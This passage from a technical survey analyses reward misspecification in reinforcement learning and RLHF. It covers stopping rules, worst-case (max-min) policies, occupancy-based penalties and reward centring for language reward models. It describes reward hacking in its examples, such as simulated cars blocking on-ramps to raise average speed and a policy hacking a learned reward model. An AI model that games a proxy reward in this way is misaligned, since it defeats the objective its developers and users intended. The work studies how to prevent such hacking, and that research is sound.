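Inside the triangle, the path runs parallel to the learned reward, so it raises the return under every reward less than 90° from the learned one. Along the edge, the path is 60° from the learned reward. The true reward is also 60° from the learned reward, but on the opposite side from the path, so it is 120° from the path and the true return falls.

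In larger tasks the path hits many boundaries and may turn at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in learned return per unit of distance never increases along the path. If a later stretch were steeper, the path could have taken a shortcut towards it earlier, because the solid is convex. Each turn therefore takes the path further from the direction of the learned reward, and return can start to fall under more of the candidate rewards in the ball. This is why a fall in true return becomes more likely with more optimisation and less likely with a smaller angle.

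Real training only approximates steepest ascent. With a bonus for randomness, for instance, the policy in the example follows a curve through the triangle as the bonus shrinks. True return peaks at only 0.15, when A, B and C have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and then falls back towards 0.

### The stopping rule

To avoid the fall, a developer needs to know when a change of policy is safe under every reward in the ball. Let η and η′ be the occupancy measures of policies π and π′, and let ‖R₁‖ be the length of the projected learned reward. For angles up to 90°, Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues states that some reward in the ball opposes the change from π to π′ exactly when

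(J₁(π′) − J₁(π)) / ‖η′ − η‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖

The left side is the learned return gained per unit of change in occupancy. Dividing it by ‖R₁‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the change and the learned reward. If this cosine is below sin θ, the angle is more than 90° − θ. Tilting the learned reward away from the change by θ then gives a reward more than 90° from the change, so the change lowers the return under that reward. If the angle is 90° − θ or less, no reward in the ball can be more than 90° from the change.

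The stopping rule is therefore to stop at the first policy where the next step would gain less than sin θ · ‖R₁‖ per unit. In the example, ‖R₁‖ is √2. The first stretch of the path gains √2 per unit, so training always completes it. The second gains 1/√2, which is half of ‖R₁‖, so training continues along it only if sin θ is at most 1/2, meaning θ is at most 30°. For larger angles, training stops at the mixture of two thirds A and one third B. With the true reward above and θ set to 60°, true return peaks at this mixture. The rule also stops at the peak of the curved path.

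The published version contains two misprints that affect implementations of the rule. The corollary stating the rule sets the length of the candidate rewards to θ, but the length should be an arbitrary fixed magnitude. The pseudocode continues training while the gain is at or below the threshold, but the condition should be at or above.

According to the corollary, the policy at the stopping point also has the best worst-case return of all policies on the path. This holds in the three-response example if one measures returns from the uniform policy, but it can fail with four responses. Suppose the learned rewards are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and θ is 20°. The rule stops when the best response has probability two thirds and the second-best has one third. In the worst case, this mixture gains 1.91 over the uniform policy, but always giving the best response gains 1.98. Moving from the mixture to the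 best response lowers the return under some reward in the ball, but that reward doesn't set the worst case.

When steepest ascent stops, no other policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the current one under every reward in the ball. So the rule stops once no further change is an improvement under every candidate reward, which may be a little before the worst-case return reaches its maximum.

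### The policy with the best worst case

A developer who isn't restricted to one training path can choose, from all policies, the one that maximises the minimum return over the ball. Proposition 4 of Karwowski and colleagues turns this max-min problem into a single objective.

Take the difference between a policy's occupancy measure and that of some baseline policy, and split it into a part x along the learned reward and a perpendicular part of length y. The worst reward in the ball tilts by θ away from the perpendicular part, so the worst-case gain over the baseline is

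‖R₁‖ · (x · cos θ − y · sin θ)

For angles below 90°, maximising this is the same as maximising x − y · tan θ. This objective rises as the policy moves in the direction of the learned reward and falls as it moves sideways, and the penalty for sideways movement grows with the angle. Every local maximum is also a global one, so an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor solution.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, derive a similar penalty for an ordinary Euclidean ball. The worst-case return is the return under the central reward minus the ball's radius times the length of the policy's occupancy measure. The worst reward in the ball lowers the reward most in the states and actions that the policy visits most, so the penalty favours policies that spread their visits. Gadot and colleagues also show that the usual method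 for robust decision problems, finding the worst case separately for each state, is too pessimistic here because it assumes that every state can have the largest error at once, whereas the ball limits the total error. The angle ball also limits the total error, so it needs a method that works with the whole occupancy measure.

In the dosage example, with the uniform policy as the baseline, the objective selects "always A" for angles below 30° and the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0) for angles above 30°. The mixture does better at larger angles because it differs from the uniform policy only in the direction of the learned reward, so y is zero.

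A known reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the policy with the best worst case over a ball of rewards may have to randomise. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that random choices can be hard to explain to practitioners, such as when a policy selects medical treatments. A patient who asks about a dose may not accept that a random draw decided whether the system hedged its answer.

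### Worst-case return depends on the baseline

The same ball gives a different answer if the baseline is "always B". "Always A" is still the best policy below 30°, but above 30° the best policy is to keep giving B. The table shows worst-case gains at 45° for three baselines:

| Baseline | Always A | Two thirds A, one third B | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform policy | 0.30 | **0.47** | −0.82 |
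| always B | −0.52 | −0.35 | **0** |
| always C | **1.41** | 0.77 | −0.52 |

A different policy is best for each baseline, even though the ball and the policies are the same. If the baseline is "always C", "always A" is best at every angle below 90°, because replacing C with A moves exactly in the direction of the learned reward.

Canonicalisation discards the additive constant, so a ball that contains (1, 0, −1) also contains (−999, −1000, −1001). If the constant can take any value, the worst-case return of every policy is minus infinity. Subtracting a baseline's return under each candidate reward fixes this, but the amount subtracted differs between candidates, so the choice of baseline affects which candidate is the worst. Theorem 1 avoids the problem because it compares two policies under the same reward, where the constant cancels.

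Proposition 4 has an implicit baseline. Karwowski and colleagues write return as the dot product of the occupancy measure and the projected reward, but the projection drops a constant that differs between rewards. For a single prompt, dropping it amounts to using the uniform policy as the baseline. In tasks with many steps, the implied baseline may not be a policy, because some of its occupancies can be negative. The published formula also uses the length of the whole occupancy measure instead of its distance from the baseline. In the example, this would wrongly move the threshold from 30° to 45°.

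The same constant arises in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The paper proves that removing shaping from every reward in a plausible set doesn't change any policy's worst-case return, but the proof assumes that shaping never shifts returns. The paper justifies this assumption by adding a common starting state with a potential of zero. With a single prompt, however, shaping only shifts returns by a constant, so the assumption rules out the differences one wants to remove.

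Methods for language models usually make the baseline explicit. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) subtracts the expected reward of a baseline policy from its max-min objective because preference data reveal only differences in reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also scores each policy relative to a fixed reference policy, usually one that represents the responses in the dataset.

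The natural baseline is the policy the developer would otherwise use. Keeping that policy guarantees a gain of zero, so the best worst-case gain is never negative. If it is positive, the new policy is better than the baseline under every reward in the ball. A uniform policy is a convenient baseline for small examples, but few developers would deploy one.

Another option is to minimise the maximum regret, as Regan and Boutilier did. The constant cancels there too, so nobody has to choose a baseline. At 45°, this criterion selects A 79% of the time and B 21%.

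### Ten thousand responses again

With 10,000 responses, even a 1° ball can contain rewards under which a change of policy lowers the return by most of its possible range. The stopping rule avoids much of this harm because it keeps the policy spread over many responses.

Suppose that the learned rewards of 10,000 responses are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and training starts from the uniform policy. Steepest ascent removes the worst responses one after another and gives the remaining ones probabilities that rise in a straight line with their reward. When a fraction q of the responses is left, the gain per unit of distance has fallen to q^1.5 times its initial value, so the rule stops when q^1.5 = sin θ. The last two columns of the table show worst-case gains over the uniform policy:

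| Angle | Share of responses left | Learned return | Worst case when stopping | Worst case for "always the best response" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 6.7% | 0.96 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| 10° | 31% | 0.79 | 0.66 | −9.0 |
| 30° | 63% | 0.58 | 0.41 | −28 |

At 1°, stopping gives up less than 5% of the available learned return and guarantees that the policy is much better than the uniform one. Always giving the best-scoring response doesn't guarantee this, since the entire error could fall on that one response. When there are many responses, the values in the first four columns barely depend on their number, but the last column gets worse as the number grows.

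So the regret bounds for large tasks are weak partly because they have to cover policies that switch from one single response to another. A policy that spreads its probability over many responses averages out the errors. However, evenly spaced rewards are a favourable case. If nearly all responses are equally bad and only a few are good, a policy can't do well while staying spread out.

### Experiments

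Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees and environments with random transitions. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and built ten learned rewards by mixing the two in different proportions. They optimised each learned reward with increasing strength, using either a shrinking bonus for randomness or a policy that chooses better actions more often. This produced 30,400 data points.

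True return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Larger angles tended to produce larger falls (correlation 0.29), and the number of states had no significant effect. The rewards were random, as in the large comparison of STARC distances, so concentrated errors were rare.

With the stopping rule, true return never fell during training. But stopping early also gives up reward in the many runs where continuing would have been harmless. The table shows how much true reward was lost with the bonus for randomness:

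| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| trees | 20% | 10% |
| grids | 29% | 21% |
| grids with a rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| grids with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The other training method gave similar figures. In some runs early stopping raised the final true reward, in one case by 62%. Even among the runs with a fall, stopping often lost more reward than it saved. In a line fitted to those runs, the average loss from stopping is 39% when the fall is tiny and zero when the fall is about 21% of the range of returns. The runs varied a lot around this line, but it suggests that early stopping is worthwhile only if large falls are likely or especially harmful. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping only where avoiding a fall is essential.

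Karwowski and colleagues generated both rewards in the test, so the rule also had the important advantage of using the exact angle between them.

### If the assumed angle is wrong

If the assumed angle is too large, the rule is still safe but stops training earlier than necessary. The guarantee fails if the assumed angle is too small. In the dosage example, if a developer assumes 20° and the real angle is 60°, the rule lets training continue to "always A". The true return there is 0, which is the same as with no stopping rule and no better than before training.

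Karwowski and colleagues leave open whether one can limit the damage from underestimating the angle. For a single step, there is a simple limit. A step that passes the test for an angle θ is at most 90° − θ from the learned reward. If the true reward is θ′ from the learned reward, the step is at most 90° + (θ′ − θ) from the true reward, so it loses at most sin(θ′ − θ) times the true reward's length per unit of change in occupancy. For an underestimate of 5°, the loss is at most 9% of that length per unit. But the length of a reward over many responses can be much larger than the range of returns, so even a small underestimate can be serious.

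Karwowski and colleagues also suggest that when the rule would stop training, the developer could consult a trusted but expensive source, such as expert judgement, to get a better learned reward and a smaller angle, and then continue training. They prove that this procedure ends at the optimal policy for the true reward if the angle shrinks towards zero. They didn't test it, and it needs a source that can both improve the reward and reliably measure the remaining error.

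When Karwowski and colleagues presented the paper online, a commenter predicted that the rule would stop too early to be useful. The experiments support this prediction for some environments but not for those with random transitions, where half the runs lost almost nothing. John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that stop being even approximately right once optimisation reaches unfamiliar behaviour, so assuming a small angle rules out the problem from the start. One of the paper's contributors replied that the angle gives every state and action equal weight. Two rewards that agree only on ordinary behaviour are therefore far apart, and the ball has to be large enough to cover this disagreement.

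This reply defends the theorem but makes the method harder to apply, because an angle with equal weights depends mostly on states and actions the agent hardly ever visits, for which developers have little data. Liu and colleagues keep the max-min approach but replace the angle with a correlation under a reference policy, which developers can estimate from ordinary behaviour.

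## The worst case over all rewards with a given correlation under a reference policy

A developer measures the correlation r under a reference policy by sampling that policy's behaviour, scoring the sample with both the learned reward and a trusted source, and correlating the two sets of scores. The reference policy is usually the starting point for optimisation, such as a language model trained to follow instructions. A guarantee based on r weakens as the optimised policy behaves less like the reference policy.

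### Hacking as falling below the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues call it hacking when optimising a proxy with a positive correlation r gives a lower true return than the reference policy. This threshold makes practical sense because a developer who ends up below it would have done better not to optimise at all.

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward penalises total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which works well as long as people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp, so a correlation measured on their driving doesn't reveal this problem.

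The other four tests include a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, an insulin controller whose proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes but gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler. The last test uses a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In all five tests, the two rewards were positively correlated under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without restriction pushed the true return well below the reference policy's.

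### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the two policies, scaled so that each adds up to 1. For every state and action, let w be the number of times more often the new policy visits it than the reference policy does. Then

χ² = (average of w over the new policy's behaviour) − 1

This is zero if the two policies behave identically. Let g be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy. The theorem states that the gain in true return, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

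(g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

with both standard deviations measured under the reference policy. Dividing by r seems to favour weak proxies, but the paper also proves that the bound can never exceed a certain multiple of √χ², and that this multiple rises with r. It is 0.21 for r = 0.4 and 0.63 for r = 0.9.

The resulting algorithm, ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. This penalty penalises rare behaviour more strongly than the usual KL penalty for language models. Making a one-in-a-million response nearly certain adds about 14 units of KL divergence but raises √χ² to 1,000.

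ORPO also compares the states that the policies reach, whereas the usual penalty compares only their actions in each state. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly lower doses than the reference policy acts almost the same in every state, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

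Their experiments produced these median true returns:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

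The evidence for comparing occupancies is stronger than the evidence for using chi-squared instead of KL. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on the states visited did even better than chi-squared, at −10.24. In the language-model experiments, the difference between the KL and chi-squared results was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true return, which a developer can't observe. Some of the strengths tested were also very low. For example, a λ of 0.01 proxy standard deviations satisfies the theorem's condition only if r is above 0.9999, so a good result at that strength would not come with a guarantee.

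### The exact worst case

Liu and colleagues work out the worst case over every reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Scale the proxy P and the true reward T to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Any such T splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part that is uncorrelated with it:

T = rP + √(1 − r²) · U

where U also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With averages taken over the reference policy's behaviour, the gain in true return is then

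gain = r·g + √(1 − r²) · average of (w − 1 − gP)·U

≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the first line, the new policy's average of U equals the reference policy's average of wU. Subtracting 1 + gP from w doesn't change this average, because U averages zero and is uncorrelated with P. The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the average of (w − 1 − gP)² is χ² − g². The two sides are equal if U is a negative multiple of w − 1 − gP. The set contains a reward with this U, so the bound is the exact worst case. The algorithm that maximises this bound is called Max-Min.

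The formula has the same form as the worst-case formula for the angle ball, with g as the movement along the learned reward, √(χ² − g²) as the sideways movement and r as the cosine of the angle. But it weights states and actions by how often the reference policy visits them, and uses that policy as the baseline.

The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues also holds for every reward in the set, so it can't be higher than the exact worst case. Both bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, those for which g is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ². The newer bound guarantees larger gains for these policies and may rank them differently, but it doesn't prove any other policy better than the reference policy.

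The worst case can occur, as the earlier example shows. There, a one-in-a-million response had a learned reward of 100 and a true reward of −1, and the correlation was 0.995. For a policy that always gives this response, g is about 99.5 and √χ² is about 1,000. The formula gives a worst case of about −1, which is what the policy gets.

### A sphere without canonicalisation

When the coverage distribution is the one induced by the reference policy, every reward with correlation r to the proxy lies at the same Pearson distance from it, which is 0.55 for r = 0.4 and 0.22 for r = 0.9. These rewards therefore form a sphere around the proxy, whereas a ball of the same radius would also contain rewards with higher correlations.

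If r and g are not negative, the sphere and the ball have the same worst case. As r rises, r·g doesn't fall and √(1 − r²) shrinks, so a higher correlation can't make the worst case worse, and the least favourable reward in the ball lies on its surface. The two worst cases can differ for a policy that lowers the proxy return. If g = −1 and χ² = 1, the worst case on the sphere for r = 0.4 is −0.4, but the change in return under the proxy itself, at the centre of the ball, is −1. Optimisation normally raises the proxy return, so this exception rarely matters.

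The lack of canonicalisation matters more. For the robot on the slippery floor, the kitchen reward and its shaped version are equivalent, but their correlation is only 0.32 if the reference policy chooses at random between staying and moving. A developer who measured this correlation would train against large errors that don't exist. Canonicalising both rewards before measuring r would fix this, and the bound would still hold because shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

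### Best-of-N

The formula needs only g and χ², which are easy to calculate for best-of-N sampling. Suppose that, for every prompt, the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses follow the same normal distribution. Then g is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) for χ², which is exact if no two responses have the same score. The last three columns show the guaranteed gain in true reward, in standard deviations:

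| N | Proxy gain g | √χ² | r = 0.4 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | −1.16 | 0.70 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 3.91 | −2.21 | 0.42 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −3.71 | −0.10 | 1.60 |

With r = 0.4, only N = 2 and N = 3 guarantee an improvement. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is largest at N = 8 and has disappeared by N = 64. More samples eventually reduce the guarantee because √χ² grows roughly with the square root of N, while the proxy gain grows much more slowly.

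Best-of-2 does well even with a weak proxy because it raises each response's probability almost in proportion to its score. If w were exactly 1 + gP, the policy would not move sideways, and the true gain would be r·g under every reward in the set.

For N = 16 and r = 0.4, the worst reward rises with the proxy score until it reaches 1.2 at about 0.8 standard deviations. It then falls to −0.3 at a proxy score of 1.5 and −2.3 at a score of 2. The correlation is still 0.4 because only about 7% of the reference policy's responses score above 1.5, but best-of-16 mostly picks from those responses.

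If the error were unrelated to the proxy score, best-of-16 would instead gain 0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71. The same correlation is consistent with both a gain of 0.71 and a loss of 1.16.

In practice, some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. Suppose these differences make up 90% of the proxy's variance. Best-of-2 chooses only between responses to the same prompt, so its proxy gain falls to 0.18, while χ² stays at 1/3. Even with r = 0.9, the worst case is then −0.08, because the correlation may come mostly from differences between prompts while the two rewards rank responses to the same prompt differently. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards before measuring r avoids this.

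Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both the proxy and true returns but their bound is never positive. In their examples, too, most of the proxy's variation comes from differences between starting states, which the policy can't influence.

### The 2026 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested Max-Min in the same five environments, again training only on the proxy. Outside the language-model test and the small tomato grid, both algorithms estimate w with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the true return and the worst-case gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations:

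| Environment | r | True return: reference | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| insulin (returns in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

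Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in every environment, and its true return was always above the reference policy's. ORPO had a higher true return in three environments, but in the pandemic simulator it fell below the reference policy, which counts as hacking. Part of Max-Min's advantage comes from better estimates of w. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator as thoroughly as their own, ORPO's worst case improved to −13,500 for traffic and −8.8 for insulin. For tomatoes it improved to −1.09, which is better than Max-Min's.

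But every worst case in the table is negative, and the reference policy's is zero by definition, so the reference policy does better than every trained policy on the criterion that Max-Min is meant to maximise. For traffic, pandemic and insulin, training started from the reference policy, so it lowered the worst case from zero. An exact optimiser could not end up below zero, so errors in the estimates of w are the likely cause.

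The reported worst-case values are less reliable than their ranking. For one fixed traffic policy, the reported worst case falls from −268 to −2,795 when r drops from 0.3 to 0.1, although the formula allows a change of only about 5%. For the language model, the paper reports a true gain of 5.38 standard deviations, but no reward can gain more than √χ², which is about 0.97 based on the paper's other figures for this policy. The true returns in the table are raw scores, so they don't have this problem.

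The language-model test used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a proxy with 70 million and a judge with 8 billion, all small by the standards of 2026. Max-Min raised the judge's average score by 0.35, ORPO by 0.54, and training on the average of five 70-million-parameter reward models by 0.15. The judge is also a learned reward, so it can be wrong too. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the large reward model in their own test, because they found that a policy could hack it as well with enough optimisation.

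Max-Min's proxy gain for the language model was 0.84 standard deviations. Under the assumptions of the best-of-N table, choosing the best of three responses would gain 0.85, with a worst case of +0.07 compared with Max-Min's −0.10. Nobody has run this comparison on the same models, but best-of-N would be a sensible baseline for future tests.

### Actions that the reference policy never takes

A correlation under the reference policy places no limit on the reward for anything that policy never does. If the new policy does any of these things, χ² is infinite and so is the worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues therefore leave trajectories where this happens out of their worst-case figures and report separately how often they detected it. In the traffic simulator, they detected it 0.038% of the time for ORPO and never for Max-Min. In the tomato environment, the rate was 0.025% for ORPO, 0.003%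 for ORPO with accurate estimates of w, and 0.001% for Max-Min. They detected no cases in the pandemic and insulin simulators, but warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

Even these small shares can determine which policy is safest. In the tomato environment, Max-Min has a better worst case than ORPO with accurate estimates only if an unvisited action can have a reward more than about 13,000 standard deviations below average. Data from the reference policy can't show whether such a reward is possible.

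A language model normally gives every response some positive probability, so the formula applies to all of them. But if a response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a policy that always gives it has a √χ² of about 10¹⁰. The response's true reward could then be billions of standard deviations below average without noticeably changing the correlation.

### Choosing r

Liu and colleagues say there is no principled method for choosing r when it is unknown. They trained policies with several values of r and chose the value whose policy had the best worst case, evaluated at that same r. This search shows which setting trains well, but it doesn't measure how closely the proxy matches the true reward. The scores are hard to compare because a higher r assumes a more accurate proxy, which makes the test easier. In the tomato environment, r = 0.2 had a better worst case than the chosen 0.4 (−0.72 against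 −1.37), but its policy spent over 200 times as long in unvisited states.

The choice of r matters a great deal. Max-Min was tested with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four environments other than the language model. In 23 of these 36 cases, the true return was below the reference policy's. For traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 improved on the reference policy, and for insulin only values of 0.7 and above did.

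At r = 0.1, the insulin policy's true return was −169,000, compared with −79,700 for the reference policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution, but a policy that was merely too cautious would stay close to the reference policy and earn about the same return. Errors in training or in the estimates of w seem a more likely explanation.

In an appendix, they suggest two better ways to handle an unknown r, but test neither. The more practical one is to obtain trusted scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculate a confidence interval for the correlation, and use its lower end as r. If 100 scored responses have a correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55. Using 0.22 instead of 0.4 reduces the guaranteed gain from best-of-2 from 0.11 to almost nothing. With 1,000 responses and the same correlation, the lower end is 0.35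 and the guaranteed gain is 0.08.

The standard formula for this interval assumes independent samples and roughly normal rewards. Successive steps of one episode are not independent, so a developer should sample many separate episodes or prompts.

They also suggest minimising regret over r. For each r, one finds the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve, then chooses the policy that falls least short of it across all values of r. This avoids picking a single r but no longer guarantees a return above the reference policy's. If r may lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 in the best-of-N example, the rule selects N = 4, which has a worst-case return of −0.02 at r = 0.4.

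## Applying the procedure to a language reward model

Answering a single prompt is a one-step decision process in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. There are no later rewards to discount and no random next state, so S′-redistribution has no effect. This makes the procedure easier to apply, but canonicalisation has to be done separately for each prompt, and the scale of the reward, which EPIC and STARC ignore, can change the policy that training produces.

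### Shaping becomes one constant per prompt

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. All responses lead to the same end state, whose potential is zero by convention, so only −Φ(x) remains for a prompt x. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, though the constant can differ between prompts. If each finished response were instead its own end state with its own potential, shaping could raise or lower the reward of any single response and would not be harmless.

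Treating each token as a separate action gives the same result. The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so transitions are still deterministic. Any potentials given to unfinished responses cancel in the total reward.

It follows that two rewards r₁ and r₂ order all policies the same way exactly when

r₂(x, y) = a · r₁(x, y) + C(x)

for every prompt x and response y, with a > 0. The constant C can vary between prompts but the factor a can't, because a change of policy may improve the answers to one prompt and worsen those to another.

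Pairwise preference data can't reveal C(x). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. Training may therefore leave a reward model with arbitrary offsets between prompts.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes the problem this causes for ensembles of reward models. A cautious developer might score each response by the lowest reward that any of several models gives it, which amounts to a worst case over a small set of plausible rewards. But if one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the lowest reward always comes from that model, and the ranking depends on it alone. The paper's remedy is a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero.

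For a distance, the remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean:

c(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − average of r(x, ·)

Value-adjusted levelling gives exactly this formula, because the value of a prompt under a fixed policy is the average reward of that policy's responses. If EPIC's action distribution is that policy's distribution of responses to the prompt, EPIC gives the same result up to an overall constant, which the correlation ignores. The two distances treat redistribution differently, but there is none here. Averaging over the reference policy's responses also makes that policy the baseline for any worst-case calculation.

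### A correlation of 0.98 between opposite rewards

Skipping this step can hide a complete reversal. Suppose there are two prompts with two equally likely responses each:

| Prompt | True rewards | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| easy question | 10, 9 | 9, 10 |
| hard question | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |

Both rewards are high for the easy question and low for the hard one, so their correlation over all four responses is 99/101, or 0.98, and the Pearson distance is 0.10. But the learned reward is higher for the worse response to each question. After centring within each question, the true rewards are 0.5 and −0.5 for both questions, and the learned rewards are −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation is then −1, the distance is 1, and fully optimising the learned reward gives the worst possible policy.

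A short formula shows how this happens. Suppose the two rewards agree perfectly on the average for each prompt, and a share b of each reward's variance lies between prompts. If w is the correlation after centring, the pooled correlation is

b + (1 − b) · w

In the example, b is 0.99 and w is −1. The language model can't choose its prompts, so it can't exploit the part of the correlation that comes from b.

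Pooled correlation can also understate agreement. If the learned rewards were 0 and −1 for the easy question and 10 and 9 for the hard one, they would order all policies correctly, but the pooled correlation would be −0.98. Since preference data don't determine the offsets, a low pooled correlation between two reward models isn't evidence that they disagree about responses.

After centring, one can compute a single correlation over all responses or average the correlations for each prompt. The single correlation matches the regret bounds because it gives more weight to prompts where more reward is at stake. Suppose that on one prompt the learned reward correctly orders two responses whose true rewards differ by 10, and on another it reverses two responses whose true rewards differ by 1. If the learned reward gets the size of both differences right, the single correlation is 0.98 and the average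 is 0. Optimising the learned reward loses 9% of the range of returns. A developer who needs acceptable behaviour on every prompt should also look at the correlation for each prompt.

Two sampled responses per prompt are enough to estimate the single correlation if there are many prompts. Centring on a small sample shrinks the variances and the covariance by the same factor, which cancels in the correlation. The separate correlations need more responses per prompt, because two points always have a correlation of +1 or −1. With only two, the average of the separate correlations is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1.

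### Why scale matters under a KL penalty

EPIC and STARC treat a reward and ten times that reward as identical. Both rewards order policies the same way, but developers usually train language models with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy under this penalty weights each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), so multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

The table shows the result for β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The middle column is for a prompt with two responses whose rewards differ by 1 before scaling. The last column returns to the question about a drug dose, where the learned rewards of the three responses are 1, 0 and −1 and the true ones are 0, 1 and −1:

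| Scale of learned reward | Probability of the better of two responses | True return in the dosage example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00 |

All three learned rewards are at distance zero from each other, yet they train different policies. In the dosage example, the policy trained with the smallest scale barely improves on the reference policy, whose true return is 0. The policy trained with the largest scale loses the whole improvement because it almost always gives the overconfident answer.

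The regret bounds still hold, because a policy that is optimal under the penalty never has a lower learned return than the reference policy. If it did, keeping the reference policy would score better. Soundness therefore covers the change from the reference policy to the optimal one, whatever the scale. But the distance no longer determines which policy training produces, and it does not bound regret if the developer also cares about the KL penalty.

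Suppose the penalty stands for real harm, such as the loss of abilities the model learned earlier. With true rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best policy has a return minus penalty of 0.62, and the reference policy has 0.50. A policy trained on learned rewards of 10 and 0 has only 0.31, so the developer would have done better not to train, even though the learned reward is at distance zero from the true one.

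Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use the same formula in reverse to infer a reward from a trained model. With the factor β that one of their equations leaves out, it reads

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

So if β is known, a policy that is optimal under the penalty reveals the scale of its reward as well as the direction. Which differences are harmless depends on how the developer uses the reward:

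| Use of the reward | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|
| best-of-N, or full optimisation without a penalty | any change that keeps the order of responses to each prompt |
| ordering all policies (STARC) | one positive factor for all prompts, and a constant per prompt |
| training with a fixed KL penalty | a constant per prompt |

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is true for the uses in the first row. With a KL penalty, the sizes of the reward gaps also matter, because they determine how much probability moves to the better response.

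A distance that keeps the scale is more suitable for penalised training. If the difference between two rewards has range s (largest minus smallest) across the responses to a prompt, the two trained policies' probabilities for any response differ by at most a factor of e^(s/β). Adding a constant to either reward for a given prompt doesn't change s. But s depends on the worst error on any response, so it is as hard to measure as the other worst-case norms. A simpler precaution is to divide each centred reward by its standard deviation under the reference policy, and to report β in the same units.

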